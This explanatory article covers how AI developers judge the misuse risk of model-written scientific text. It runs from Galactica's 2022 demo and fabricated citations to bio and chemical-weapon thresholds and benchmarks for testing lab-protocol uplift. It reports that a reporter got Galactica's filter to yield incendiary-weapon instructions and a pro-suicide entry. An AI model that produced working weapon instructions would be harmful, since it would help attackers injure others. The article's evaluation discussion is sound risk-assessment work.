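# Misuse risks of AI-generated scientific content: judging whether a model gives dangerous instructions and how to release it

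## Galactica and the fear of dangerous scientific text

Large language models can write text that reads like professional science, including papers, literature reviews, laboratory procedures and research plans. Most of this text is harmless and much of it is useful, but some could help a person build a weapon or cause other serious harm. The companies that train these models therefore have to judge how great the danger is before they decide who may use them. Most of the evidence for these judgements concerns biology, followed by chemistry. The practice is young, and Meta had no settled method to follow when it put Galactica, a language model for science, on the open web in November 2022. The dispute that followed mixed up two different fears.

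*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of five language models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, or weights, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The team trained them on 106 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). About 83% of the tokens came from 48 million scientific papers, although the team had only the abstracts for some 40 million of these. The rest was mostly program code, encyclopedias, textbooks, and databases of chemical compounds and proteins. Most language models of the time were trained on enormous unsorted scrapes of the web, and the team wanted to know whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection could do as well. On some technical tests it did better. Given the names of well-known equations, the largest Galactica model wrote out 68.2% of them correctly, compared with 49.0% for GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model.

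Meta offered Galactica as a way to deal with information overload. One preprint server received an average of 516 papers a day in May 2022, and search engines only point researchers to documents they still have to read. Taylor and colleagues argued that a language model could combine the contents of those documents and write a review or encyclopedia article.

The public demo opened on 15 November. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) reports that visitors could type in a request and get back a literature review, a wiki article, lecture notes or an answer to a question. Meta closed the demo on 17 November but left the model weights up for download. In a statement that Vice quoted, the company said that it had paused the demo and that the models remained available to researchers.

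Whether a model is hosted or released as open weights matters a good deal for misuse. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can monitor what people ask of it, change how it responds, or switch it off, as Meta did with the Galactica demo. Open weights are parameters that anyone may download, run and alter on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Galactica was available in both forms. Closing the demo removed access for casual visitors, but anyone with some skill and the right hardware could still run the model, and even the largest version needed only a single server with specialised chips.

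### Why fluent text can be false

A language model writes by repeated prediction. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in Galactica's case has 50,000 entries. The program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Training is what makes the probabilities good. For a passage made up of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the training procedure adjusts the weights so as to make this sum small:

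$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The sum is small when the model's predictions match the kind of text scientists write, whether or not that text is true. The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2022), in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, pointed out that a model that makes up facts can still do well by this measure.

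References show the effect clearly because they have such a regular form. Each Galactica reference was a paper's title followed by the first author's surname. In a trial with a mid-sized version of the model, Taylor and colleagues gave it the name of a machine-learning method and asked for the paper that introduced it. When their dataset mentioned that paper 500 times or more, the model gave the right reference in 78.6% of cases and never invented one. When the dataset mentioned it only once, 13.8% of the references were right and 54.5% were to papers that do not exist. The training text contained many titles on related subjects, enough for the model to compose a believable new one, but hardly anything about the paper it needed.

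The team also tried identifying each paper by a code instead of its title. For the rarest papers, this reduced the share of invented references to 3.5%, but it also reduced the share of correct ones to 1.8%. Nearly all the rest pointed to real but wrong papers. The team kept the titles, which were more accurate overall. Users complained that week about references to imaginary papers, a fault that Meta's researchers had already measured and reported in an appendix.

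Galactica made errors in explanations as well as in references. Two academics writing for The Conversation asked it to explain technical ideas from their own fields. Its answers used the right vocabulary but got details wrong, for example by mixing two related algorithms. The academics could see the errors because they already knew the answers, but newcomers to the field, who had the most to gain from an explanation, could not have seen them.

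### What Meta's researchers tested

The Galactica paper has a section on harm. Two of its tests concern stereotypes. One of them, CrowS-Pairs, gives a model 1,508 pairs of sentences and measures how often it rates the more stereotyped sentence as more probable. A model with no preference would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5%, GPT-3 67.2%, and OPT, an earlier model from Meta, 69.5%. To test for toxicity, the team gave Galactica 5,000 sentence openings to continue, and an automatic scorer rated the results far less toxic than those of other models. The last test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects. The largest Galactica model picked the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT. Taylor and colleagues still called this low, and they concluded that bad data could not be the whole reason language models do poorly at this task, since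 they had chosen their own training text carefully.

The Galactica team listed mostly technical limitations: reliance on open-access sources, a bias towards citing already popular papers, patchy general knowledge, and no representation of three-dimensional shape, which matters in chemistry. Under future work they added verification, writing that users need "assurances that their generations are correct and factual".

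The paper and its appendices do not test whether Galactica would give dangerous instructions on request, such as how to make a weapon, or whether those instructions would be any good. The closest test is a set of 166 multiple-choice virology questions from a general exam for language models. The largest version of Galactica scored 48.2% on these questions. That score measures textbook knowledge and provides almost no evidence of whether a person could carry out laboratory work by following the model's text.

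The demo had a filter, but it blocked some legitimate requests and let some dangerous ones through. According to Vice, the computer scientist Willie Agnew found that requests about "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing. Tristan Greene (2022), a reporter for the technology site The Next Web, got the demo to produce a research paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass, a wiki entry on the benefits of suicide, and instructions for making an incendiary weapon.

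### The argument over the demo

Michael Black, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tried Galactica on subjects he knew well. "In all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative," he wrote. He considered the model a danger to science. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reports that he expected its text to end up in real submissions, where researchers would find citations to papers they had never written and other authors would copy those citations. He did not think a warning about errors on the website would help, since it would not accompany text copied elsewhere. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had the more basic objection that language models have access only to the distribution of word forms in their training data, and so have no access to truth. Galactica's low TruthfulQA score, despite its carefully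 chosen training text, fits her view.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, defended the project. He compared Galactica to a driving assistant in a car, which helps a driver who is still responsible for steering. He also observed, Ng reports, that the long-feared misuse of language models had largely not happened. He was plainly annoyed when the demo closed, writing, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it," and adding, "Happy?"

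LeCun's argument from experience had some force in 2022. The Decoder similarly noted that models of comparable power were already free to download and that no flood of machine-written fake news seemed to have followed. But a record of little misuse covers only the models that existed at the time and the misuse that somebody noticed, so it would leave out a false citation that nobody checked. LeCun's answer to Greene was weaker, because he only referred him to the paper's section on toxicity and bias, which doesn't discuss weapons.

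Ng took a position between the two camps. He admired the research but saw a risk of large-scale fakery. He objected that Meta had released the demo before anyone had weighed its benefits against its harms, a task for which the field had no robust framework. He would have preferred limited-access trials, in which outsiders confirm that a product is useful while its developers look for ways to reduce the harm and write down their reasoning. He also suspected that some of the anger was really about Meta, since Stability AI had released an image generator with few safeguards and met little criticism.

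A year later Ross Taylor, the paper's first author, gave an account of the launch, which the software developer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. Taylor wrote that eight people had built Galactica, about a tenth of the usual number for such a project at the time, and that they were overstretched and released "a base model without checks". A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or decline some of them. The team wanted to learn what scientific questions people would ask, and it relied on good faith and on four disclaimers about hallucinations, which are false content that a model presents as fact. Taylor acknowledged that the team "should have known better".

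Joelle Pineau, who was Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that people had mistaken a research project for a product, and that Meta took the demo down so that nobody would be misled into using it as one. She also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models. The published figures only weakly support that claim, as Galactica led OPT by just five percentage points on one truthfulness test.

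In February 2023, Meta released its next language model, Llama, more cautiously. Researchers had to fill in a form to get the weights, and LeCun blamed the reception of Galactica for the extra step. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

### False text and dangerous text

Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* (2022) described Galactica's output as "racist, dangerous, and incorrect". Much of the coverage grouped the complaints in this way, but errors can make instructions less dangerous. Greene said that the instructions for the incendiary weapon were incorrect, though he did not explain how he had checked. If he was right, a person who followed them might get hurt but would probably not end up with the weapon, so correct instructions would have been a greater danger to the public.

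False text harms the people who believe it, often the users themselves, such as a student who learns the wrong mechanism or a scientist who cites a paper that does not exist. Accurate instructions for causing harm give the user what he wanted and hurt other people. The two problems therefore need different remedies. A warning that the text may contain errors may protect an honest reader, but it gives useful advice to someone planning an attack. Better accuracy reduces false text but makes dangerous text more harmful. Galactica's unreliability probably gave some protection, because a beginner planning harm would have been no better than an honest beginner at telling the sound steps from the invented ones. That protection weakens as models improve.

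A developer also can't simply remove the dangerous subjects, because much of biology and chemistry is dual use, meaning the same knowledge or tool serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Vaccine researchers need to grow viruses, and an attacker would need to as well. Sorting requests by topic alone therefore blocks legitimate ones, as the filter that blocked the word "AIDS" did.

Protocols, the step-by-step written procedures for laboratory tasks, raise particular concern because they bring a reader closer to acting than general facts do. But even a correct protocol may make little difference if the reader could have found it anyway. The important measure is therefore uplift, or how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other resources they already have, usually the internet. Nobody measured Galactica's uplift. Its scientific training text came from open-access sources,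 so an accurate answer might have added nothing to what a reader could find in an afternoon of searching. It might also have added a lot by gathering scattered information into one clear page, which is what Meta had built Galactica to do.

Developers try to limit harmful use by training a model to refuse certain requests, screening requests and answers with separate programs, checking who the users are, and monitoring what they do. Most of these safeguards depend on the developer controlling the computer that runs the model. Galactica's filter was part of the website demo, so it had no effect on downloaded copies of the model.

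Meta had closed its Galactica demo to keep people from trusting false text, but by 2026 the concern had moved to capable models whose answers might be good enough to use. OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April of that year, and by September was offering it worldwide, but only to eligible organisations through what it calls trusted access (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). The news site AI Directory reported that the company had limited access over concerns about harmful use. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a later version, lists many biological and chemical tests meant to judge the model's risks. The Galactica paper also tested its model on biology and chemistry, but only to measure how well it performed, not whether its abilities were dangerous.

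## Deciding which harms to test for

Before testing a model for danger, a developer has to decide which harms to look for. Because much of biology and chemistry is dual use, the text alone doesn't determine what harm it could do, so an evaluator has to specify the text, the person who will use it and the harm that could result. Galactica's critics mostly didn't do this, so they put the model's fabricated citations and its instructions for an incendiary weapon in the same complaint.

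AI-written scientific text can harm people in three main ways. Wrong advice can injure the person who follows it. Fabricated science can deceive readers who trust the published record. Working instructions can help someone injure others. As models improve, wrong advice should become rarer, but fake papers will be harder to spot.

### Wrong advice

Laboratories are an obvious place to look for injuries from wrong advice, because researchers now ask chatbots how to handle things that burn, explode or infect. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models recognise such hazards. The team, from the University of Notre Dame and IBM, was concerned that an "illusion of understanding" would lead researchers to trust models too much.

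The team began with 765 multiple-choice questions on laboratory safety, based on the rules of the US workplace safety agency. It later added 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, from which it made 3,128 open-ended tasks. In these tasks the model reads about an experiment and must identify the hazards or predict what would happen if somebody made a particular mistake. The scenarios are closer to real use than the multiple-choice questions, which list the hazard among the possible answers. A researcher who asks for help with an experiment may not have thought of the hazard, so the model has to raise it unprompted.

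None of the 19 models that Zhou and colleagues tested scored above 70% on identifying hazards. The commercial models did well on the multiple-choice questions but had no clear advantage on the open-ended tasks, and the models were weaker on the chemistry scenarios. The blog post *Contextual Distraction* (2026), written when the study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence that January, highlighted a result that the abstract omits. The team had tried retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The added material could make a model do worse, even though one would expect a safety manual to help.

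These scores may overstate the risk. The team last revised its preprint in June 2025, so all 19 models are older than the ones people were using at the end of 2026, and newer models may well do better. A hazard missed in a test also would not necessarily lead to an accident, because an experienced chemist would notice many of the omissions and most laboratories have supervisors and protective equipment. The danger is greatest for someone who works alone and knows too little to question the answer.

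*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report in a medical journal, describes a 60-year-old man who had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department with hallucinations. He was also convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, according to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*. His doctors diagnosed bromism, a form of chronic poisoning that has been rare for decades. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal range of 0.9 to 7.3, according to *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*. He spent three weeks in hospital.

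The injury is well documented, but ChatGPT's part in it is less certain. The doctors never saw the man's conversations and could only guess that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 a similar question, its answer included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning. They suspected that the man had read about replacing chloride for some other purpose, such as cleaning. Headlines simplified the story, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) complained that the New York Post had sensationalised a less dramatic article. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to a request for comment by pointing to the company's terms of service.

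If the doctors guessed correctly, a true statement may have harmed the man, since bromide can replace chloride in some uses, though not in food. An evaluator who checked only for accuracy would have passed the answer. A better test would give the model a question with an unstated, dangerous purpose and see whether it asks what the person intends to do.

### Fabricated science

Michael Black worried that findings invented by Galactica would enter the scientific literature and other researchers would build on them. Such papers are hard to count because a good fake looks like an ordinary paper. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues (2025) instead counted papers that are easier to identify, those that used NHANES, a large public survey of Americans' health and diet, to link one factor to one medical condition. They found 341 in 147 journals. An average of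 about four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by early October.

The survey makes this kind of paper easy to produce because it records hundreds of facts about each person. An author can pair almost any of these facts with almost any disease, run a standard calculation and fill in a standard text. The usual statistical test will show a connection in about one in twenty pairs that have none, so an author who tries enough pairs will find something to publish. When Suchak and colleagues corrected the findings of 28 papers on depression for the number of associations that researchers had tested, only 13 of the 28 remained statistically significant.

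The number of these papers rose sharply as chatbots became widely available. The team suspected a combination of AI tools and paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers to people who want publications, but the study doesn't prove that AI wrote the papers. The data were genuine, so many of the papers are better described as careless or opportunistic than as fabricated. They still show how easily someone can produce misleading science when the writing takes almost no effort.

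Preprint servers are exposed to this because they publish papers before peer review. In October 2025 arXiv, the main server for computer science, announced that its computer science section would stop taking review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It was receiving hundreds of reviews a month and considered many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv can apply the rule without determining whether a machine wrote a paper. However, the rule also excludes honest authors whose reviews and position papers have not been accepted elsewhere, and it does not stop research papers with invented results.

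A developer can do less about fake papers than a publisher can. Honest scientists pay for a model that can write a convincing paper, so a test of that ability would mostly measure the quality of the product. The large AI companies accordingly leave fake papers out of their frameworks for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a danger only if existing tools could not already produce it and its harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. People forged papers long before chatbots, and journals can retract them. OpenAI also counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, which excludes the man with bromism. A forged drug trial might still injure a great many patients, but the exclusion of fake papers explains why nearly all the tests in developers' safety documents concern working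 instructions.

### True information that helps an attacker

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His definition excludes false information, so a fabricated finding is not an information hazard, and neither are Galactica's instructions for an incendiary weapon if they were as wrong as Tristan Greene said.

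Several of Bostrom's categories apply directly to language models. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help, such as Bostrom's example of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public. An attacker has to search through many possible methods to find a good one, so anyone who narrows that search helps the attacker, even if the facts they share are available in a library.

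This is a serious objection to the common defence that a model only repeats what is on the internet. The defence has some force when the reader already knows what to look for, but much less when the model has picked a few promising items out of thousands. But Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an adversary who notices that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A model that refuses one narrow question while answering all the related questions could likewise suggest that the answer is valuable.

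Bostrom did not try to weigh these hazards against the benefits of information or estimate how common they are. By his definition, much of ordinary biology carries some hazard. An evaluator needs to know who is reading the information before deciding which hazards matter.

### The ladder of actors

Evaluators usually rank possible attackers by skill and resources. The lowest level is a novice with little or no laboratory experience, followed by someone with some training, such as a science degree, then an expert, and finally a state programme with its own staff, money and buildings. Far fewer people are at the higher levels, but they could do more damage. Developers therefore have to consider two separate risks, that a model will let many more people do what experts can already do and that it will let a few experts do something new.

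The main thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI follow this division. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and one for novel ones (CB-2). OpenAI's corresponding levels are High and Critical.

| Actor | What the actor mainly lacks | Matching threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Basic knowledge and laboratory skill | None |
| Person with some training | Specialist knowledge and practical experience | CB-1, High |
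| Expert, or a well-funded team | The rarest specialist skills | CB-2, Critical |
| State programme | Varies with the state's wealth and science | None of its own |

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and to deploy them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's earlier definition covered help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, and included nuclear and radiological ones. The new definition replaces "or" with "and", so on a literal reading a model that helped only with production would have met the old definition but might not meet the new one.

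A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which is the same level as the science graduates in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. A model might help a microbiology graduate a good deal but a complete beginner hardly at all, so a trial in which beginners gain nothing is weak evidence that a model is below CB-1 or High.

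Both companies also have to say what they measure the help against. For High, OpenAI compares the model with unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021, before ChatGPT. The fixed date keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed, as they might if evaluators compared each new model with the one before it. But the comparison doesn't measure how much a particular release adds to the danger when people already have other capable models.

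A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to Anthropic's footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and the resulting event would be at least comparable to COVID-19. "Otherwise" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

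Anthropic revised this threshold in May 2026. The older wording, which the web page *CB Threat Models* preserves, covered significant help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with weapons potentially far worse than COVID-19. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes Anthropic's view that the new wording only clarifies the old, so that its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold still hold. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company documents, points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone. The two wordings differ in substance. Under the new one, the model must be able to stand in for a specialist rather than just help, but by July the weapon only had to match COVID-19. A model that could replace a specialist in work on a weapon of about that severity would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

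A model can reach Critical in two ways. It may enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to the agents that US health authorities put in their most serious class. Or, once connected to laboratory equipment, it may carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. The second way doesn't fit on the ladder, because there is no skilled person for the model to help. It also covers known threats, so a model could be Critical without producing a novel one.

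Neither scheme has a separate level for states. According to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, but its July 2026 policy has no separate threshold of this kind. A rich state needs a model less because it can hire the specialists itself, while a poorer one may closely resemble the well-funded team in CB-2.

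Helping a science graduate copy a known weapon is far from helping a team design a new one, and a model that saved experts months of work might fall between the two. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes warning levels in between, based on which bottlenecks a model has eased. The post notes that Anthropic had already introduced protections against novel weapons for a model that it placed below CB-2. Extra levels would make such decisions easier to explain, but would also give evaluators more boundaries to dispute. OpenAI's definitions may change too. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after a model came close to the Critical level for cyberattacks.

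### Four hard examples

The definitions are easiest to apply to extreme cases, such as a complete weapon design. Most scientific text is far less extreme, so the definitions are also worth trying on more ordinary documents.

Suppose a model writes the equivalent of an accurate textbook chapter on how a virus infects cells. An attacker might learn from it, but he could learn the same things from a textbook. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, would put this in the lowest of its three tiers, where a model offers little beyond public information or a search engine. A model that also answers follow-up questions and corrects each misunderstanding is somewhat more helpful to an attacker than a chapter, and OpenAI counts "skill-building" among the biological capabilities it tracks. An evaluator should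 therefore test long conversations as well as single answers.

A vaccine protocol is a harder case because parts of it may be exactly what an attacker needs. Even so, a detailed procedure does not necessarily count as High, since the lowest tier in OpenAI's governance framework includes step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. The middle tier, which has the same definition as High, requires help more like that of an expert at one's side, including accurate troubleshooting when an experiment fails. There is a good reason for this distinction. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, so a correct protocol can still fail when an inexperienced person follows it. The rule's weakness is that it depends on the reader. A graduate who has done similar work may need only the parameters, in which case the protocol alone could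 be enough.

A review that gathers scattered public facts can be dangerous even if none of them is secret. This is Bostrom's attention hazard, and the governance framework covers only part of it. The framework puts gathering public information "within distinct domains" in its lowest tier, but combining facts across domains is a different skill, which usually takes a team or a very well-read expert. *CB Threat Models* lists this kind of synthesis among Anthropic's reasons for thinking that one of its models had probably crossed CB-1. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is also a problem here, because a reader with unlimited library access and patience could in principle assemble any review of public facts, so by that baseline the model would add nothing. Real attackers have limited time and may not recognise which papers matter. A fair comparison would measure how far people get in a fixed period with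 and without the model.

A grant application contains few instructions. It explains why a project is worth doing, what the researchers will try and in what order, and what they will need. A novice could do nothing with it, but an expert might find the most valuable part of the work there, a feasible plan. A dangerous application therefore belongs near CB-2, even though it has less technical detail than the vaccine protocol. Someone could also use an application to deceive, by giving a respectable purpose to obtain money or materials for a harmful one. Every scientific statement in it might be accurate while the applicant lies about their intentions. A test of the model's text can't detect this, which is one reason some developers also check who their users are.

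### Why biology comes first

OpenAI has a joint category for biological and chemical threats, but it tests biology first and uses the results as indicators for both. It says it does this because biological threats could be more severe. An infectious agent can spread from person to person, so a small release might become an epidemic. A chemical harms only the people it reaches, so an attacker who wants more victims generally has to make and spread more of it. Nuclear weapons could be worse than either, but OpenAI notes that much of the information is classified and that the materials are very hard to get, so a company can't fully study the danger on its own.

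The severity of biological harms is a sound reason to test for them first, but the results are a poor measure of a model's ability in chemistry. Whether a model can find the mistake in a virology experiment is weak evidence of whether it can plan a chemical synthesis. Chemical attacks may also be easier to carry out. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, failed with biological weapons before killing more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Priorities also depend partly on how much harm an incident must cause to count. The Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, which favours biology. OpenAI's governance framework includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths, a figure that a chemical attack could reach much more easily.

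Public evidence on chemistry is limited. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) lists six tests under the heading of biological and chemical danger. They cover laboratory protocols, virology, and the design of proteins and DNA, but not chemical weapons. OpenAI also tested the model on medicinal chemistry, including how well it predicts whether a drug is toxic, but only to measure how useful it is to drug researchers. The later addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 does list chemical tests among its risk tests.

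Anthropic has consulted only a few specialists about chemical weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of one of its models, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2. But it found that this conclusion rested heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. With so few experts, one person's blind spot could change the result.

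*SoSBench* (Jiang et al., 2026), a set of hazardous requests from six scientific fields, covers chemistry more broadly. Two models from 2025 were among those tested. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 84.9% of the requests, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 50.3%. These figures measure how often a model answers requests that its developer's policy would have it refuse. A chemist would still have to check whether the answers were correct.

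## Checking whether a model's instructions would work

The most direct way to check whether a model's instructions are correct would be to follow them in a laboratory, but for a weapon that would mean making it. Evaluators instead test the model on ordinary laboratory problems whose answers they already know, or have specialists check its output for mistakes.

Fluent prose is poor evidence that a protocol would work, because most errors in a protocol don't affect how well it reads. *LabCompiler* (2026), a study of automatic protocol repair, lists some typical ones: a temperature that is wrong for the reaction, a missing step that a later step depends on, or materials for a different number of samples than the procedure prepared. A reader notices such errors only by keeping track of what is in each tube and what the next step requires.

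### Multiple-choice tests

The method that takes the least work is a multiple-choice test, because a program can mark it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that the company built with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, and used on its flagship model of September 2026. It has 60 questions with four choices each, so guessing would earn about 25%. The questions focus on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The most common expert answer was correct on 80% of them.

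GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct. Out of 60 questions, that means 38 correct answers, 16 that the model declined to give in full, and six wrong ones. OpenAI makes this adjustment to get an upper limit on the model's ability. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, leaves out refused questions instead, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The model beats the experts with either adjustment but falls well short of them on its unadjusted score.

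### Planted errors

As with LabSafety Bench, a list of choices gives away part of the answer, and ProtocolQA shows how much this can help a model. The research organisation FutureHouse made ProtocolQA as part of LAB-Bench, a larger set of biology tests. The question writers took published protocols and changed or removed a step. Each question describes the result of following the flawed protocol, and the model must work out what would correct the protocol. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used the multiple-choice form, with 82 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 90.7% on the multiple-choice form, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model.

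OpenAI removed the answer choices from 108 ProtocolQA questions, so the model has to write a short answer. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 41.4% on this version, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. The comparison is imperfect because the models and question sets differ. But a leading model from late 2026 is unlikely to know only half as much about common protocols as one from 2025, so removing the choices probably accounts for much of the gap.

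To get a human baseline, OpenAI gave the open-ended questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a median score of 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%. In 2026 OpenAI used the same 54% as its threshold for concern but described it as the 80th percentile, which one expert in five would exceed. A consensus and a percentile are different statistics, so what it would mean for a model to pass depends on which one the 54% is. Under either description, GPT-6 Astra scores below the threshold and close to the typical expert.

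Open-ended answers are hard to mark because a model can list ten possible faults and get credit for the one that matches, while a person in a laboratory might need weeks to try all ten. *LABBench2* (2026), a successor to LAB-Bench, therefore tells the model to return only one important error. Its question writers also had to choose errors that would clearly ruin the result, which limits disputes about whether another answer was equally good.

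Even so, a model told that a protocol contains an error has a large advantage over a user who has no reason to suspect one. Planted errors are also limited to the mistakes a question writer thinks of. *LabCompiler* addresses the second problem by including protocols written by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, in which experts had marked the teams' real errors. The model has to repair the whole text without damaging the correct parts. This is closer to what a user needs, since correcting one step doesn't help if the model spoils another.

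### Failed experiments

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to test whether models can diagnose mistakes in carrying out a protocol, using procedures that are not available online. Scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down 52 protocols they had used. They had to significantly change at least several steps of any protocol that came from a publication. They wrote three questions for each protocol, 156 in all. For each question, they introduced a realistic mistake, such as poor technique in breaking up a sample, and described the failed result. Other experts reviewed the questions, and another 12 answered them for comparison.

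The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers a narrower field in more depth. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, developed it with virologists, who wrote and reviewed the questions. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it covers laboratory methods with possible dual use but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. The model has to select every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely succeeds because there are 16 possible selections with four statements and 1,024 with ten.

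| Test | Expert score | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, with Gryphon Scientific | 80% (consensus) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% (about the 80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |

Surprisingly, the model does worse than strong experts on ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published protocols, but better than them on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished ones that OpenAI designed to be less familiar. This may be partly because the comparison groups were small and an expert in one field knows little about the procedures of another. Still, memorised protocols can't easily explain the model's high score on TroubleshootingBench.

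Models had passed human experts on the VCT by early 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted a year later that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. The 36 virologists in the original study averaged 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 47.7% in November 2025, Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and SecureBio had measured about 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra by that December.

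That average doesn't mean virologists fail to solve four-fifths of their problems, because an expert who judges seven statements correctly and the eighth wrongly gets no marks for the question. As a rough illustration, suppose a question has six statements and each judgement is independent. Someone who is right about each statement 78% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time, and someone who is right 91% of the time would do so about 57% of the time. A moderate difference in accuracy on single statements can therefore produce the large gap between experts and models.

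Small differences in score between models are even less informative. When Anthropic updated the software that runs its VCT evaluation, two unchanged models switched order. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55%, and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%.

### How errors add up

Most laboratory projects have many steps, and a high success rate on each can still give a low chance of finishing. Suppose a procedure has twenty steps, that a person following the model's instructions succeeds at each with the same probability, and that success at one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing all twenty is the single-step probability multiplied by itself twenty times:

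$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 \qquad\qquad 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

If instructions have about 20 steps and each step works 95% of the time, the whole procedure fails in nearly two attempts out of three. Cutting the error rate at each step from 5% to 1% more than doubles the chance of success.

Now suppose that the person notices every failure at once and can repeat the step one time, again with a 95% chance. A step is lost only if both tries fail, which happens with probability $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. The chance of completing the procedure becomes

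$$(1 - 0.05^2)^{20} = 0.9975^{20} \approx 0.95$$

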